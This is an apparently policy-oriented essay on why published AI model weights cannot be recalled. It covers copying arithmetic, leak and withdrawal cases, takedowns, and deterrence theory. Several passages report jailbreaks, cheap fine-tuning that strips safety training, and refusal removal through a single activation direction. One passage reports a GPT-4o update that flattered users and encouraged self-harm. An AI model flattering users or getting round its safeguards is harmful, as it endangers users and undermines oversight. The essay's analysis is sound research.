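# Why published AI model weights cannot be recalled, and what that means for enforcement

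## What it means to publish a model's weights, and who might try to stop it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Developers in China, the United States and Europe publish such models, and by 2026 the best of them trailed the leading closed models by only months. Some governments and researchers want to be able to stop the release of a model that could help people make weapons or break into computer systems. But a developer who publishes weights cannot control the copies other people make, so punishing the developer afterwards leaves those copies in use.

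Most current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, until the network produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review published by the UK government, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Some open-weight models need specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device.

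"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Some also attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such conditions restrain anyone determined to ignore them, and point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

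### What the owner can still do after launch

The usual alternative to publication is a hosted model. Users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API, a channel for requests from other software), and the weights stay on servers the owner controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after launch: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy.

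A company can roll back a model it hosts, but not the copies of an open-weight model that users have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that could not be rolled back and that users were then downloading more than three million times a month. A host can also withdraw a model entirely. The Next Web reported that Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 worldwide in summer 2026 after a US export-control order.

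A host can install a correction once for every user, whereas a developer of open weights can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. A host that sees a user probing for ways into other people's computers can also ban that user's account, but when a model runs on private hardware, nobody except the user sees the requests. Developers often release content filters alongside open weights, and these help people who want them, but anyone running the model can leave them out.

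Hosting a model does not give its owner complete control. Users jailbreak hosted models by finding prompts that get past their safeguards, and researchers have removed safeguards from a closed model through its owner's customisation service. Toh and Jain argue that the owner can detect that kind of attack and revoke the attacker's access.

### The stages before publication

A developer first obtains computing power by buying specialised chips or renting them from a cloud provider. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text and other data through the model for weeks or months. The largest runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines this base model with further examples and feedback, and usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests. At the hosted launch, customers start using the model, while the weights stay on the owner's servers.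 To publish the weights, the developer uploads the files to a public site such as Hugging Face, the main repository for open models.

These stages can overlap, and a developer may skip the hosted launch. Some developers add steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff at the Chinese company Z.AI, reports that Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American open-model developer Thinking Machines, describes another intermediate step, hosted fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In the hosted version, customers do this on the provider's machines without receiving the weights, and the provider can still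 monitor them and revoke access.

### Why some people want certain releases stopped

The main technical worry is that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues observe that one professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model for ordinary users to download.

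Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts better, because a user cannot simply reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reported joint research in which filtering resisted malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences that developers add after training. Filtering is still a partial remedy, because a user can supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

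Some of the harm has already happened. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. The larger fears concern capabilities that hosted models have only recently gained. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic gave early access only to a small group of trusted organisations. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in such skills. A gap of that size would give defenders only months before anyone could download a model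 with the same capabilities. The gap may matter even more in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that models could soon help people weaponise viruses quickly, while a defence would take years to organise.

Releases differ in how much they add to these dangers. The largest models need costly hardware and expert staff, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from them lies mostly with well-resourced actors. A release may also add little to what is already available. Thinking Machines published its Inkling models partly for that reason, after it fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this comparison has a weakness, because a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

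### Why others value open weights

Scientists need weights for some kinds of work that an API does not permit, such as tracing how a model arrives at its answers. Safety research benefits too, since much of what is known about how easily refusal training can be removed comes from studying the internals of open models. This research found, for example, that altering a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove refusal training. Hospitals, companies and public bodies can run an open model on their own premises and keep sensitive data there. Speakers of languages that large firms neglect can adapt one at a small fraction of the cost of training a new model.

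There is also an economic and political case for publishing weights. In July 2026, well over a hundred companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), after the release of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 set off a debate in the United States, as Axios reported. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, free customers from dependence on a single supplier and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. They accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but reject prohibition as the answer. Their argument about dependence has some force, because an owner who can withdraw a dangerous hosted model can also withdraw a useful one from customers who rely on it.

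Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei does not want a ban on open weights as a category either. He wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The harder disagreement is about what a government should do when a particular model looks dangerous. The essay *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, but argues that blocking one should still require extraordinary evidence.

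### Who might try to stop a release

Here, the releaser is whoever publishes the weights, usually a firm but possibly a state body or a person who has stolen or leaked them. An enforcer is a government or group of governments that tries to stop or punish a release.

The United States is an obvious candidate to restrict open weights, though it has moved cautiously. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and advised the government to build up its ability to monitor open-weight models. By mid-October 2026 the government had still not banned Chinese open-weight models. It was relying on technical defences, procurement bans and domestic competition, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

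China may matter more, because most of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese firms, and Beijing, unlike Washington, has direct authority over those firms. President Xi Jinping encouraged openness in a speech in July 2026 but also called for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. The European Union already expects developers of the most capable models, including open ones, to test them and report serious incidents. Joint action is also conceivable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing open-weight risks as an area of mutual interest, since the models cross borders and no single developer controls them.

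An enforcer can try to prevent a release, deter it, or limit the harm afterwards. It can prevent a release by, for instance, denying the developer chips or ordering it not to upload the files. It can deter one by threatening to penalise whoever publishes the weights. After publication, it can limit the harm by getting websites to remove copies, restricting the services that run the model, or helping potential victims to protect themselves. These later measures can still be useful. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right points.

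### The claim to be tested

Writers on open weights often draw conclusions about timing from the fact that a release cannot be undone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that everything done before a release matters more because the release is irreversible. Tse and colleagues conclude that safeguards must either take effect before release or keep working once other people have the weights. Both works are mainly about what developers should do. Applied to governments, the same reasoning leads to the stronger claim that enforcement must act before publication.

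Criminal law relies heavily on the threat of punishment even for killing, which is irreversible, partly because the police seldom know in advance who is going to kill. So irreversibility alone does not show that open weights need a different approach. Whether they do depends on three questions.

Recalling a model means removing every usable copy from circulation. If anyone can do this, a government could allow a doubtful release, wait for evidence of harm and then withdraw the model.

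If the threat of a penalty reliably kept dangerous weights private, a government could pass a law and leave enforcement to the courts, without having to intervene in any particular release.

To stop a release, an enforcer has to notice a dangerous model, assess it, decide what to do and act before the developer uploads the files. If the warning comes too late for that, the enforcer must depend on rules already in force or on limiting the damage, however strong the case for stopping the release.

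## Whether published copies can be recalled

To recall a published model, an enforcer has to reach every copy, including those on offline drives. The difficulty depends on how many people hold the files and how quickly they can replace the copies that the enforcer takes down.

### How copies multiply

Most copies begin on a model hub such as Hugging Face. Large models are split into several files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, has 96 numbered weight files, most of them around 17 GB, and some small files of code and settings. One user's complete copy of it on Hugging Face takes up 1.56 TB.

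Anyone who has downloaded a model can make a duplicate, called a mirror, by uploading the files to another account, another hub or rented storage. The mirror works exactly as well as the original. A hub can delete every mirror on its own servers, including forks, which are duplicates that users make inside a site without downloading anything, but it cannot delete copies on users' own computers. After Microsoft withdrew a speech model in 2025, a commenter on Hacker News warned that forks on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, would not survive if the platform decided to delete them all.

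Some developers publish weights without using a hub. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent. *Background*, a chapter of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2024 report on open weights, describes BitTorrent as a protocol built to evade control by any one party.

Whoever starts a torrent runs a program that cuts the files into pieces and publishes a list of hashes, one for each piece. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from the piece's contents, and changing even one character of the contents gives a different hash. Downloaders can fetch pieces from strangers because their software discards any piece that does not match the list, and they start passing on the pieces they have while they wait for the rest. They may find one another through a central server called a tracker, but closing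 it need not stop the download, since each participant's computer can keep a small part of a shared address book. A torrent stops working if the people still online no longer have every piece between them. Participants can also see one another's network addresses, which gives an enforcer some chance of identifying them.

Users also alter the files by fine-tuning a model, merging it with another, or compressing it by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantisation). Soon after Kimi K3 came out, the software company Unsloth published several compressed versions, the smallest 594 GB. These derivatives have different hashes from the original, so a hub that automatically blocks the original's hashes will miss them and has to recognise the model from its name, structure or weights. Casper and colleagues list methods for tracing the origins of modified models among the field's open technical problems.

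### The arithmetic of copying and deletion

Even a very large model is quick to copy. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported on release day that Kimi K3 was 1.56 TB. The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, gives no file size, but it lists 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights) stored at about four bits each, which comes to 1.4 TB. Scaling factors and some parts stored at higher precision plausibly account for the difference.

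The files fit on a single 2 TB drive. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which is a fast home or office line, copying them takes

1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 12,480 seconds,

or about 3.5 hours. Suppose that everyone who holds the model passes on one copy in each such period. The number of copies then doubles every 3.5 hours, so that one copy becomes 64 after 21 hours and 128 shortly after 24. On a smooth curve, that is about 120 copies in a day.

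This assumes that every holder has a gigabit line in both directions, uses all of it for copying and always finds someone new who wants the files. Over a 100-megabit line, one copy takes 35 hours, so nobody has finished the first one after a day. Most people who download a model never upload it anywhere, and willing recipients eventually run out. But copying can also be faster than this assumes, because a hub serves many people at once and compression makes the files smaller. The 594 GB version of Kimi K3 takes about 80 minutes on a gigabit line.

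Now suppose that 1,000 people hold the model, and that an enforcer gets each of them to delete it with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The expected number of surviving copies is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Both inputs matter a great deal:

| Holders | Chance that each deletes | Expected survivors | Chance that no copy survives |
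|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

With ten holders, an enforcer could reasonably hope to recall every copy. There might be so few if a developer had shared the weights under contract with a few named testers, or if someone noticed a leak within minutes. With 1,000 holders, each would have to comply with a probability of about 99.995% for the enforcer to have a 95% chance of removing every copy.

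The assumption that copies are deleted independently is the one most likely to be wrong, and the error can favour the enforcer. If one company stored all 1,000 copies and had a 99% chance of deleting them all, the expected number of survivors would still be ten, but the chance that none survived would be 99%. It therefore matters whether users have copied a model to their own drives or only forked it inside a hub. Differences between holders work against the enforcer, because one person determined to keep the files reduces the chance of complete deletion to zero, even if the other 999 comply. And 99% is a generous estimate for people who went out of their way to get a model that a government wants removed.

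Deletion also has to be permanent, because at the doubling rate above, a single surviving copy becomes 1,000 again in about 35 hours. The enforcer could not easily tell when it had finished, since it cannot inspect drives it does not know exist. Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle to track the spread of open models even when nobody is hiding them.

### What happened to leaked and withdrawn models

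Meta lost control of its LLaMA language models in March 2023. It had offered them on 24 February to approved researchers who accepted a noncommercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that someone posted a torrent of the whole package on the forum 4chan about a week later. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta did not deny the leak. Futurism's *Loose Lips* reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said Meta was filing takedown requests.

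A developer known as shawwn has published an account of setting up one mirror. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, but among the files that had already arrived, shawwn found a working link to Meta's own server, which delivered the models at 220 megabytes per second, and shared it publicly. Meta shut the link off within two hours. Shawwn then spent 90 minutes copying everything to a Cloudflare storage service that does not charge for downloads, and changed a download script on GitHub to fetch the files from there. The announcement of the mirror got more than 140,000 views. Shawwn thought Meta could probably identify the leaker, because it seemed to have issued a separate link to each approved researcher. Identifying the leaker would have helped Meta punish them, but it would not have recovered the files.

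On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which asked it to remove shawwn's repository and alleged that all or most of the repository's forks infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the request to the entire network of 403 repositories. However, shawwn's repository mainly pointed people to the weights, which were on Cloudflare and in the torrent. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material, that GitHub restored it, and that Meta apparently took no further legal action. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host that receives a valid counter-notice generally puts the material back unless the complainant goes to court.

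A developer can fail to recall even its own release, despite acting quickly. Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a language model, on Monday 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. In a statement the next day, which Android Authority reproduced, the developers said they had accidentally missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet.

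Businesses also had copies. The hosting company OctoAI put WizardLM-2 online for its customers at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it, then ran its own toxicity tests, described in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. By 26 April a user had listed copies of deleted WizardLM models in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024), warning that nobody had checked whether they were identical to the originals. That uncertainty may deter some people, but anyone who recorded the official hashes before the deletion can check a copy in minutes.

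VibeVoice is a family of speech models from Microsoft, and its text-to-speech version can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. Microsoft records in its project notes, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it released this version on 25 August 2025, found people using it in ways it had not intended, and removed the code on 5 September. The company also took down the largest set of weights, VibeVoice-Large, but continued to offer a smaller set.

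A user called aoi-ot had uploaded a copy of VibeVoice-Large by 4 September. The maintainers of a community version on GitHub say this backup was made on that date, after Microsoft had taken the original down, whereas AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* dates the upload to the day before the removal. In either case, the copy was up within about a day of the removal. About a week later, aoi-ot's account listed 18,200 downloads of the large version. AEmotion Studio, which makes software for running such models, built its own mirror from that copy in 2026 and restored the code that Microsoft had removed. Another user took a copy from ModelScope, a Chinese hub, and put it on Hugging Face as *VibeVoice 7B*. That user noted that the model's licence allowed redistribution and invited any rights holder who disagreed to file a complaint. A compressed derivative, *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*, is now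 available too, and needs about 13 GB of memory on a single consumer graphics card. In 2026 a commenter on Hacker News still called the withdrawn model the most impressive speech generator they had run on their own machine.

These cases show how little time a developer has to withdraw a model before others copy it. Microsoft acted within hours for WizardLM-2 and within eleven days for VibeVoice, and both withdrawals came too late. But three cases are too few to generalize from, and the sample is biased. A withdrawn model that nobody had copied would leave no mirrors and attract no headlines, so an unknown number of models may well have disappeared for good. The files were also small by current standards. VibeVoice-Large is 17.6 GB, which takes less than three minutes to copy on a gigabit line. Kimi K3 is almost 90 times as large, and far fewer people have room to keep a copy out of curiosity.

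The effort behind the removals was also modest. No government had made it a crime to possess the models, and Microsoft had itself published VibeVoice under a licence that permits copying. A state that raided mirror operators and prosecuted downloaders would surely remove more copies than Meta's letter did. But to recall the model, it would have to reach every holder, and other countries would have to do the same. The copy of VibeVoice from ModelScope shows that deleting a model from one country's hub does not remove it from another's.

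### Cutting use without recalling the model

Short of recall, an enforcer can still make a model much harder to find. GitHub argued, in a comment that NTIA quotes, that content on the internet is obscure by default and that whether it becomes widely available depends on the platforms that help people discover it. Removing a model from the main hubs does not affect the copies people already have, but a newcomer who searches for it by name will no longer find an official page with instructions and a working download.

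Takedowns mostly affect casual users, but also developers who want a dependable source for a product and do not want to explain to a client where the files came from. They do little to stop anyone who downloaded the model earlier or knows which forum to ask. Identifiable holders with something to lose may comply even when they could refuse. In May 2026, AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reported that Heretic, an open-source project, had deleted derivatives of Meta's Llama models from every repository it controlled after receiving a legal notice. It could not delete copies that others had downloaded.

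A takedown needs a legal basis, and copyright often does not provide one. The licence on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone copy, modify and distribute the model free of charge, so a mirror that follows its conditions does not infringe copyright. Even without such a licence, the complainant may have to show that copyright covers weights. The argument against this, made in a draft counter-notice posted on GitHub during the LLaMA dispute, is that weights are the output of a mathematical process and not a creative work. A government that wanted hubs to remove a dangerous model would probably need a law written for that purpose.

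Such a law could make hosting companies liable, as copyright law already can. Under Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform avoids liability for its users' infringements if it follows a formal notice-and-takedown procedure, as GitHub explains in a post on copyright enforcement. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to remove material before any dispute over it is settled. A similar rule for weights would reach model hubs and cloud storage firms, and through them most people who use a model for ordinary purposes. It would not reach torrents, private drives, or hosts in countries that do not cooperate. It would also encourage platforms to remove harmless models whenever someone complained, which is one reason GitHub and other technology companies have argued in court for a narrower standard of liability.

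The companies that run models for other people are an even better target. On the day Kimi K3 came out, Willison counted seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different hosts. These providers are registered businesses with bank accounts. Most people who use a model of this size will depend on one because they cannot run the model themselves. If a government orders a provider to drop the model, all its customers lose that access at once, much as they would with a closed model. A less drastic order could require the provider to check customers' identities and watch for misuse. Moonshot's licence also requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and has revenue above 20 million dollars over twelve months, so a government with authority over Moonshot could tell it to refuse those agreements. Companies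 that use the model only internally do not need one.

Procurement bans, which the United States already relied on in 2026, stop public bodies from using a model and can extend to their contractors. A general ban would affect more users, since banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses would usually comply, but it would be harder to enforce against individuals. When reports of a possible American ban on Chinese models circulated in July 2026, Uko (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is probably right about hobbyists at home but too pessimistic about large firms, which have auditors and keep records of the software they run. As Khawam argues, export controls can also restrict businesses that supply or use a model after publication, though they don't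 remove private copies.

Criminals and foreign intelligence services are largely out of reach of all these measures. The main obstacle they face is practical.

### How far hardware limits the users

NTIA said in 2024 that legal measures such as takedown requests should work better on large and heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Kimi K3 is a good test of this because of its size. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* puts the memory needed for the full model at 1.6 TB, about a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. In *This might be the cheapest GPU type for Kimi K3*, a user called ghostplant reports that even a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators had trouble starting the model, but that one with eight older AMD chips, which customers can rent from Microsoft's cloud, could hold all of it.

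So full-speed use requires a specialised machine, but only one. Most users would realistically have to rent it, and a cloud company can ask who they are and cut them off. The company may not know what to look for, since a customer renting one machine for a few days resembles thousands of others. Users can also avoid this supervision by buying the hardware, renting in a country with laxer rules, or accepting a worse or slower model.

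Compression makes a model worse. Unsloth's 594 GB version needs about 610 GB of memory. To measure the loss in quality, the company counted how often its compressed versions and the original ranked the same token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. The smallest version agreed with the original 79% of the time, and an 861 GB version 90%. These figures do not translate directly into ability, because a model may recover from an unusual word choice in an essay, while one wrong step in a long piece of code can spoil everything after it. Poor compression can also ruin a model. Unsloth found that another user's version predicted text far less well than its own, despite being slightly larger.

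People who accept slow output can run the whole model using ordinary memory instead of the fast memory on accelerator chips, or even by reading the weights from disk as it runs. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *cpu + ram, no gpu*, a user estimated that someone could build a server with 3 TB of ordinary memory from older parts for about $10,000. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives a speed of one or two tokens per second for an earlier, smaller Kimi model, heavily compressed and run on a machine with one 24 GB graphics card and 256 GB of ordinary memory. At that rate a 1,000-word answer takes between ten and twenty-five minutes, and models that write out long reasoning before they answer take longer.

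Hardware therefore limits how much people can do with a model more than whether they can use it at all. Running thousands of copies of Kimi K3 around the clock to search for weaknesses in software takes a data centre, which an enforcer can watch. But a patient person can get answers to twenty questions about a pathogen using hardware that costs about as much as a used car. Smaller models need even less, and the VibeVoice derivative runs on a single graphics card. The cost also falls over time, because chips improve and developers fit more ability into fewer weights.

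### Whether old models stop mattering

Models fall out of use as they go out of date, even without enforcement. Few people have a reason to run the LLaMA models of 2023 when much better ones are free. If a government can make a dangerous model awkward to use for a year, most legitimate users will have switched to newer models by the end of it, and the remaining copies will sit unused on old drives.

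The argument works best where attackers and defenders compete. A model that finds software flaws is less useful to attackers once the software's owners have used better models to find and fix the same flaws, so even a few months of restricted use can be valuable. The argument works less well where an old capability remains sufficient. If a model can guide a novice through making a toxin, its instructions remain correct after a better model is released. A withdrawn model can also stay popular for a long time if its developer's later releases do not replace what it did, as with VibeVoice.

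Whether a large cut in a model's use is enough depends on the kind of harm. Fraud and synthetic sexual abuse images increase with the number of people who have a convenient tool, so removing a model from hubs and hosting services could prevent much of the damage even if thousands of copies remained. But a biological attack could come from one capable group with one working copy, and that group would be among the least likely to delete its files when asked. Measures that sharply reduce overall use would therefore do less to reduce this risk.

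## What the threat of punishment can and cannot prevent

Even if nobody can recall a dangerous model, the threat of punishment may still deter developers from publishing it. The enforcer does not need to learn of a release in advance, because the developer always knows about it and can hold it back. But deterrence works only if the developer stands to lose more than it gains by publishing, and believes that the enforcer would carry out the threat after the weights were public.

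### The releaser's calculation

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, this means that a releaser publishes when

B > p × S.

B is the benefit of publishing compared with the best lawful alternative, such as selling API access to the model. p is the probability of punishment, and S is the size of the punishment in money or its equivalent.

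Suppose publishing is worth $100 million more to a firm than hosting. A 50% chance of a $150 million penalty costs the firm $75 million on average, so it publishes. To stop it, the enforcer must raise the penalty above $200 million, raise the probability above two thirds, or make the lawful alternative more attractive, for instance by buying hosted access for public bodies.

The benefit B can include more than money, and Becker counts psychological rewards as income too. A firm may publish to win users, recruit engineers or undercut a rival's prices. Someone who leaks weights on principle may value the act more than anything a court could take away.

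For many crimes, p is low because the police do not know who did it. Someone who publishes weights wants people to download them and usually announces the release, so the uncertainty comes later. The enforcer has to prove who uploaded the files, have some power over that person or firm, and choose to use it. If the chances of these three things are 95%, 60% and 50%, p is about 29%, and the penalty must exceed roughly $350 million to outweigh the same $100 million benefit.

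Becker reports a common view among judges that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, this is true only of people who like risk, while extra severity does more to deter cautious people. He cites early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that certainty usually mattered more. A large listed company is probably cautious. A start-up that will run out of money unless it attracts attention may prefer to gamble, partly because its owners cannot lose more than they invested. A near-certain modest penalty could deter such a company more than a small chance of a huge one.

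### Why an enforcer might not punish

Once the weights are public, much of the harm is sunk, an economist's term for a loss that no later decision can change. Punishing the releaser cannot change that, and it costs the enforcer something. If the enforcer looks only at what it can still affect, punishment makes sense when

r × H > C,

where H is the harm that the next dangerous release would cause, r is the amount by which the punishment lowers the probability of that release, and C is the cost of punishing. If a penalty costs the enforcer's own economy $300 million, and the next release would do $5 billion of damage, the punishment has to lower its probability by more than six percentage points.

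Some punishments cost society much more than others. A fine on a domestic company costs society little because, as Becker points out, the money only changes hands. Sanctions on a foreign developer may provoke retaliation and cut domestic businesses off from a model they already use. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes Chinese open models as widely used by American start-ups and larger businesses. When some officials suggested that they were about to restrict those models, Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, led a campaign to defend open weights. MacCarthy thinks the campaign partly explains why the administration apparently left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety reviews.

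The benefit of punishing a release may also shrink by the time the enforcer has to decide. After one model with a dangerous skill is public, a second model with the same skill adds little harm, so deterring its release prevents little. The enforcer then has to justify the penalty as a way to deter the release of more capable models that do not yet exist. It may also have no victims to point to yet, because misuse can take months to appear.

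A releaser can work all this out beforehand, and one who doubts the enforcer's resolve will assume a low p. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, find an extreme version of this result for extortion. If carrying out a threat would leave the person who makes it worse off, and that person cannot commit to doing so, the threat cannot extract any money because the victim knows it will not be carried out. However, their model assumes that nobody can repeat a threat after carrying it out, so it fits a government facing a single release by a single foreign laboratory better than one facing new releases every few months.

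The threat of punishment can be credible even when the harm cannot be undone, as it is for murder. Prosecutors are employed to bring such cases, a trial costs the state very little, and the state has a lasting interest in discouraging other killings. Punishment can also stop an offender from doing further harm. A developer that has published one dangerous model may well be training a stronger one, and an enforcer can withdraw the chips or licence it needs to finish. The threat is therefore weakest when punishment is expensive and discretionary and similar cases are rare. Sanctions on an important foreign laboratory nearly fit this description, but a fine on a domestic firm does not.

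### How to make the threat credible

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people can make a threat believable when they would rather not carry it out. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) describes his main answer as giving up some of one's freedom to back down. A general burns the bridges behind his troops so that the enemy knows they cannot retreat, and a politician makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. These commitments work only if reversing them is impossible or very damaging to whoever made them.

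A government can commit itself to punishing violators by passing a law with a mandatory penalty. Schelling advised leaving as little room for judgment as possible, because once a threat has failed, both sides would like an excuse not to carry it out. A ban on publishing "dangerous" models would offer plenty of excuses, since experts could argue for a year over whether a model qualified. A rule against publishing any model above a certain size without a test certificate would be much easier to apply. But it would also cover harmless models, and a legislature could still repeal it if a banned model became popular.

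A government can also hand the decision to people with different incentives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of independent central banks. Firms and trade unions set prices and wages according to the policy they expect, so a country may do better with a central banker who will stick to a policy than with a politician who responds to the public interest of the moment. An agency whose only job was to enforce release rules would probably worry less than a trade ministry about starting a dispute.

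Some penalties could take effect without anyone deciding to impose them. A developer might have to pay a deposit before a large training run and forfeit it if the weights appeared online without approval. The enforcer would have to intervene to spare the developer, so reluctance or delay would leave the penalty in place.

A government's reputation can also help make its threats credible when releases recur. If it punishes the first offender, even when doing so isn't worthwhile for that case alone, later developers have more reason to believe its threats. Schelling suggested breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the early ones serve as demonstrations. But a reputation takes several cases to build, and a change of government can end it abruptly.

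Schelling argued that a threat can leave punishment partly to chance, because a modest probability of a very large loss may be enough to deter and is easier to believe than certain punishment. If exclusion from a market would cost a firm $2 billion, the firm should forgo a $100 million benefit when it puts the probability of exclusion above 5%. The American reviews of closed models seem to rely on this kind of threat. MacCarthy calls them voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or other intervention.

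Threats can also backfire if an enforcer announces a ban long before it takes effect, because the announcement may hasten the releases the ban is meant to prevent. Schelling observed that the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes the threat. A developer that expects a ban has a reason to publish before it takes effect, and most legal systems do not allow criminal penalties for something that was lawful at the time.

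### Liability for harm and rules that apply earlier

A government could make releasers pay for whatever harm follows, as the law does with most accidents, instead of penalizing publication itself. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) lists four considerations for choosing between this kind of liability and safety rules that apply before anyone is harmed: whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, who knows more about the risk, and how much each system costs to run.

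A companion paper shows how the first two weaken liability. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a party that causes harm h, owns assets y and has a probability q of facing a suit expects to pay

q × min(h, y),

because a court cannot collect more than the party has. Suppose that a release causes $10 billion of harm, the developer has $500 million, and victims have a 50% chance of bringing a successful case. The developer expects to pay $250 million, or 2.5% of the harm, and will spend far too little on avoiding it.

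In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls people and firms "judgment proof" if they cannot fully pay what a court finds they owe. The largest technology firms could pay for the damage from a good deal of fraud, but no company could pay for a pandemic. A state-backed laboratory may have government money behind it, but a foreign court would struggle to collect it. Legal fees alone could bankrupt a small group, so a larger fine would hardly deter it more. Prison is a stronger threat than a fine to people without money, but only if a court can reach them. Nobody can collect from an anonymous uploader without first identifying them.

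Even a well-known developer can escape liability for harm, because victims have to connect their injury to its model. Tse and colleagues note that users can strip out watermarks and other labels, which makes it harder to trace an incident to a model. After a cyberattack, investigators might recover the malicious code without learning which model wrote it. Tracing harm is about as hard for a large firm's model as for a small group's, and harder for a state-backed laboratory's if its government withholds evidence. The problem is much less serious when the offence is publishing the weights, since a named developer does that in public. An anonymous uploader may escape liability in either case.

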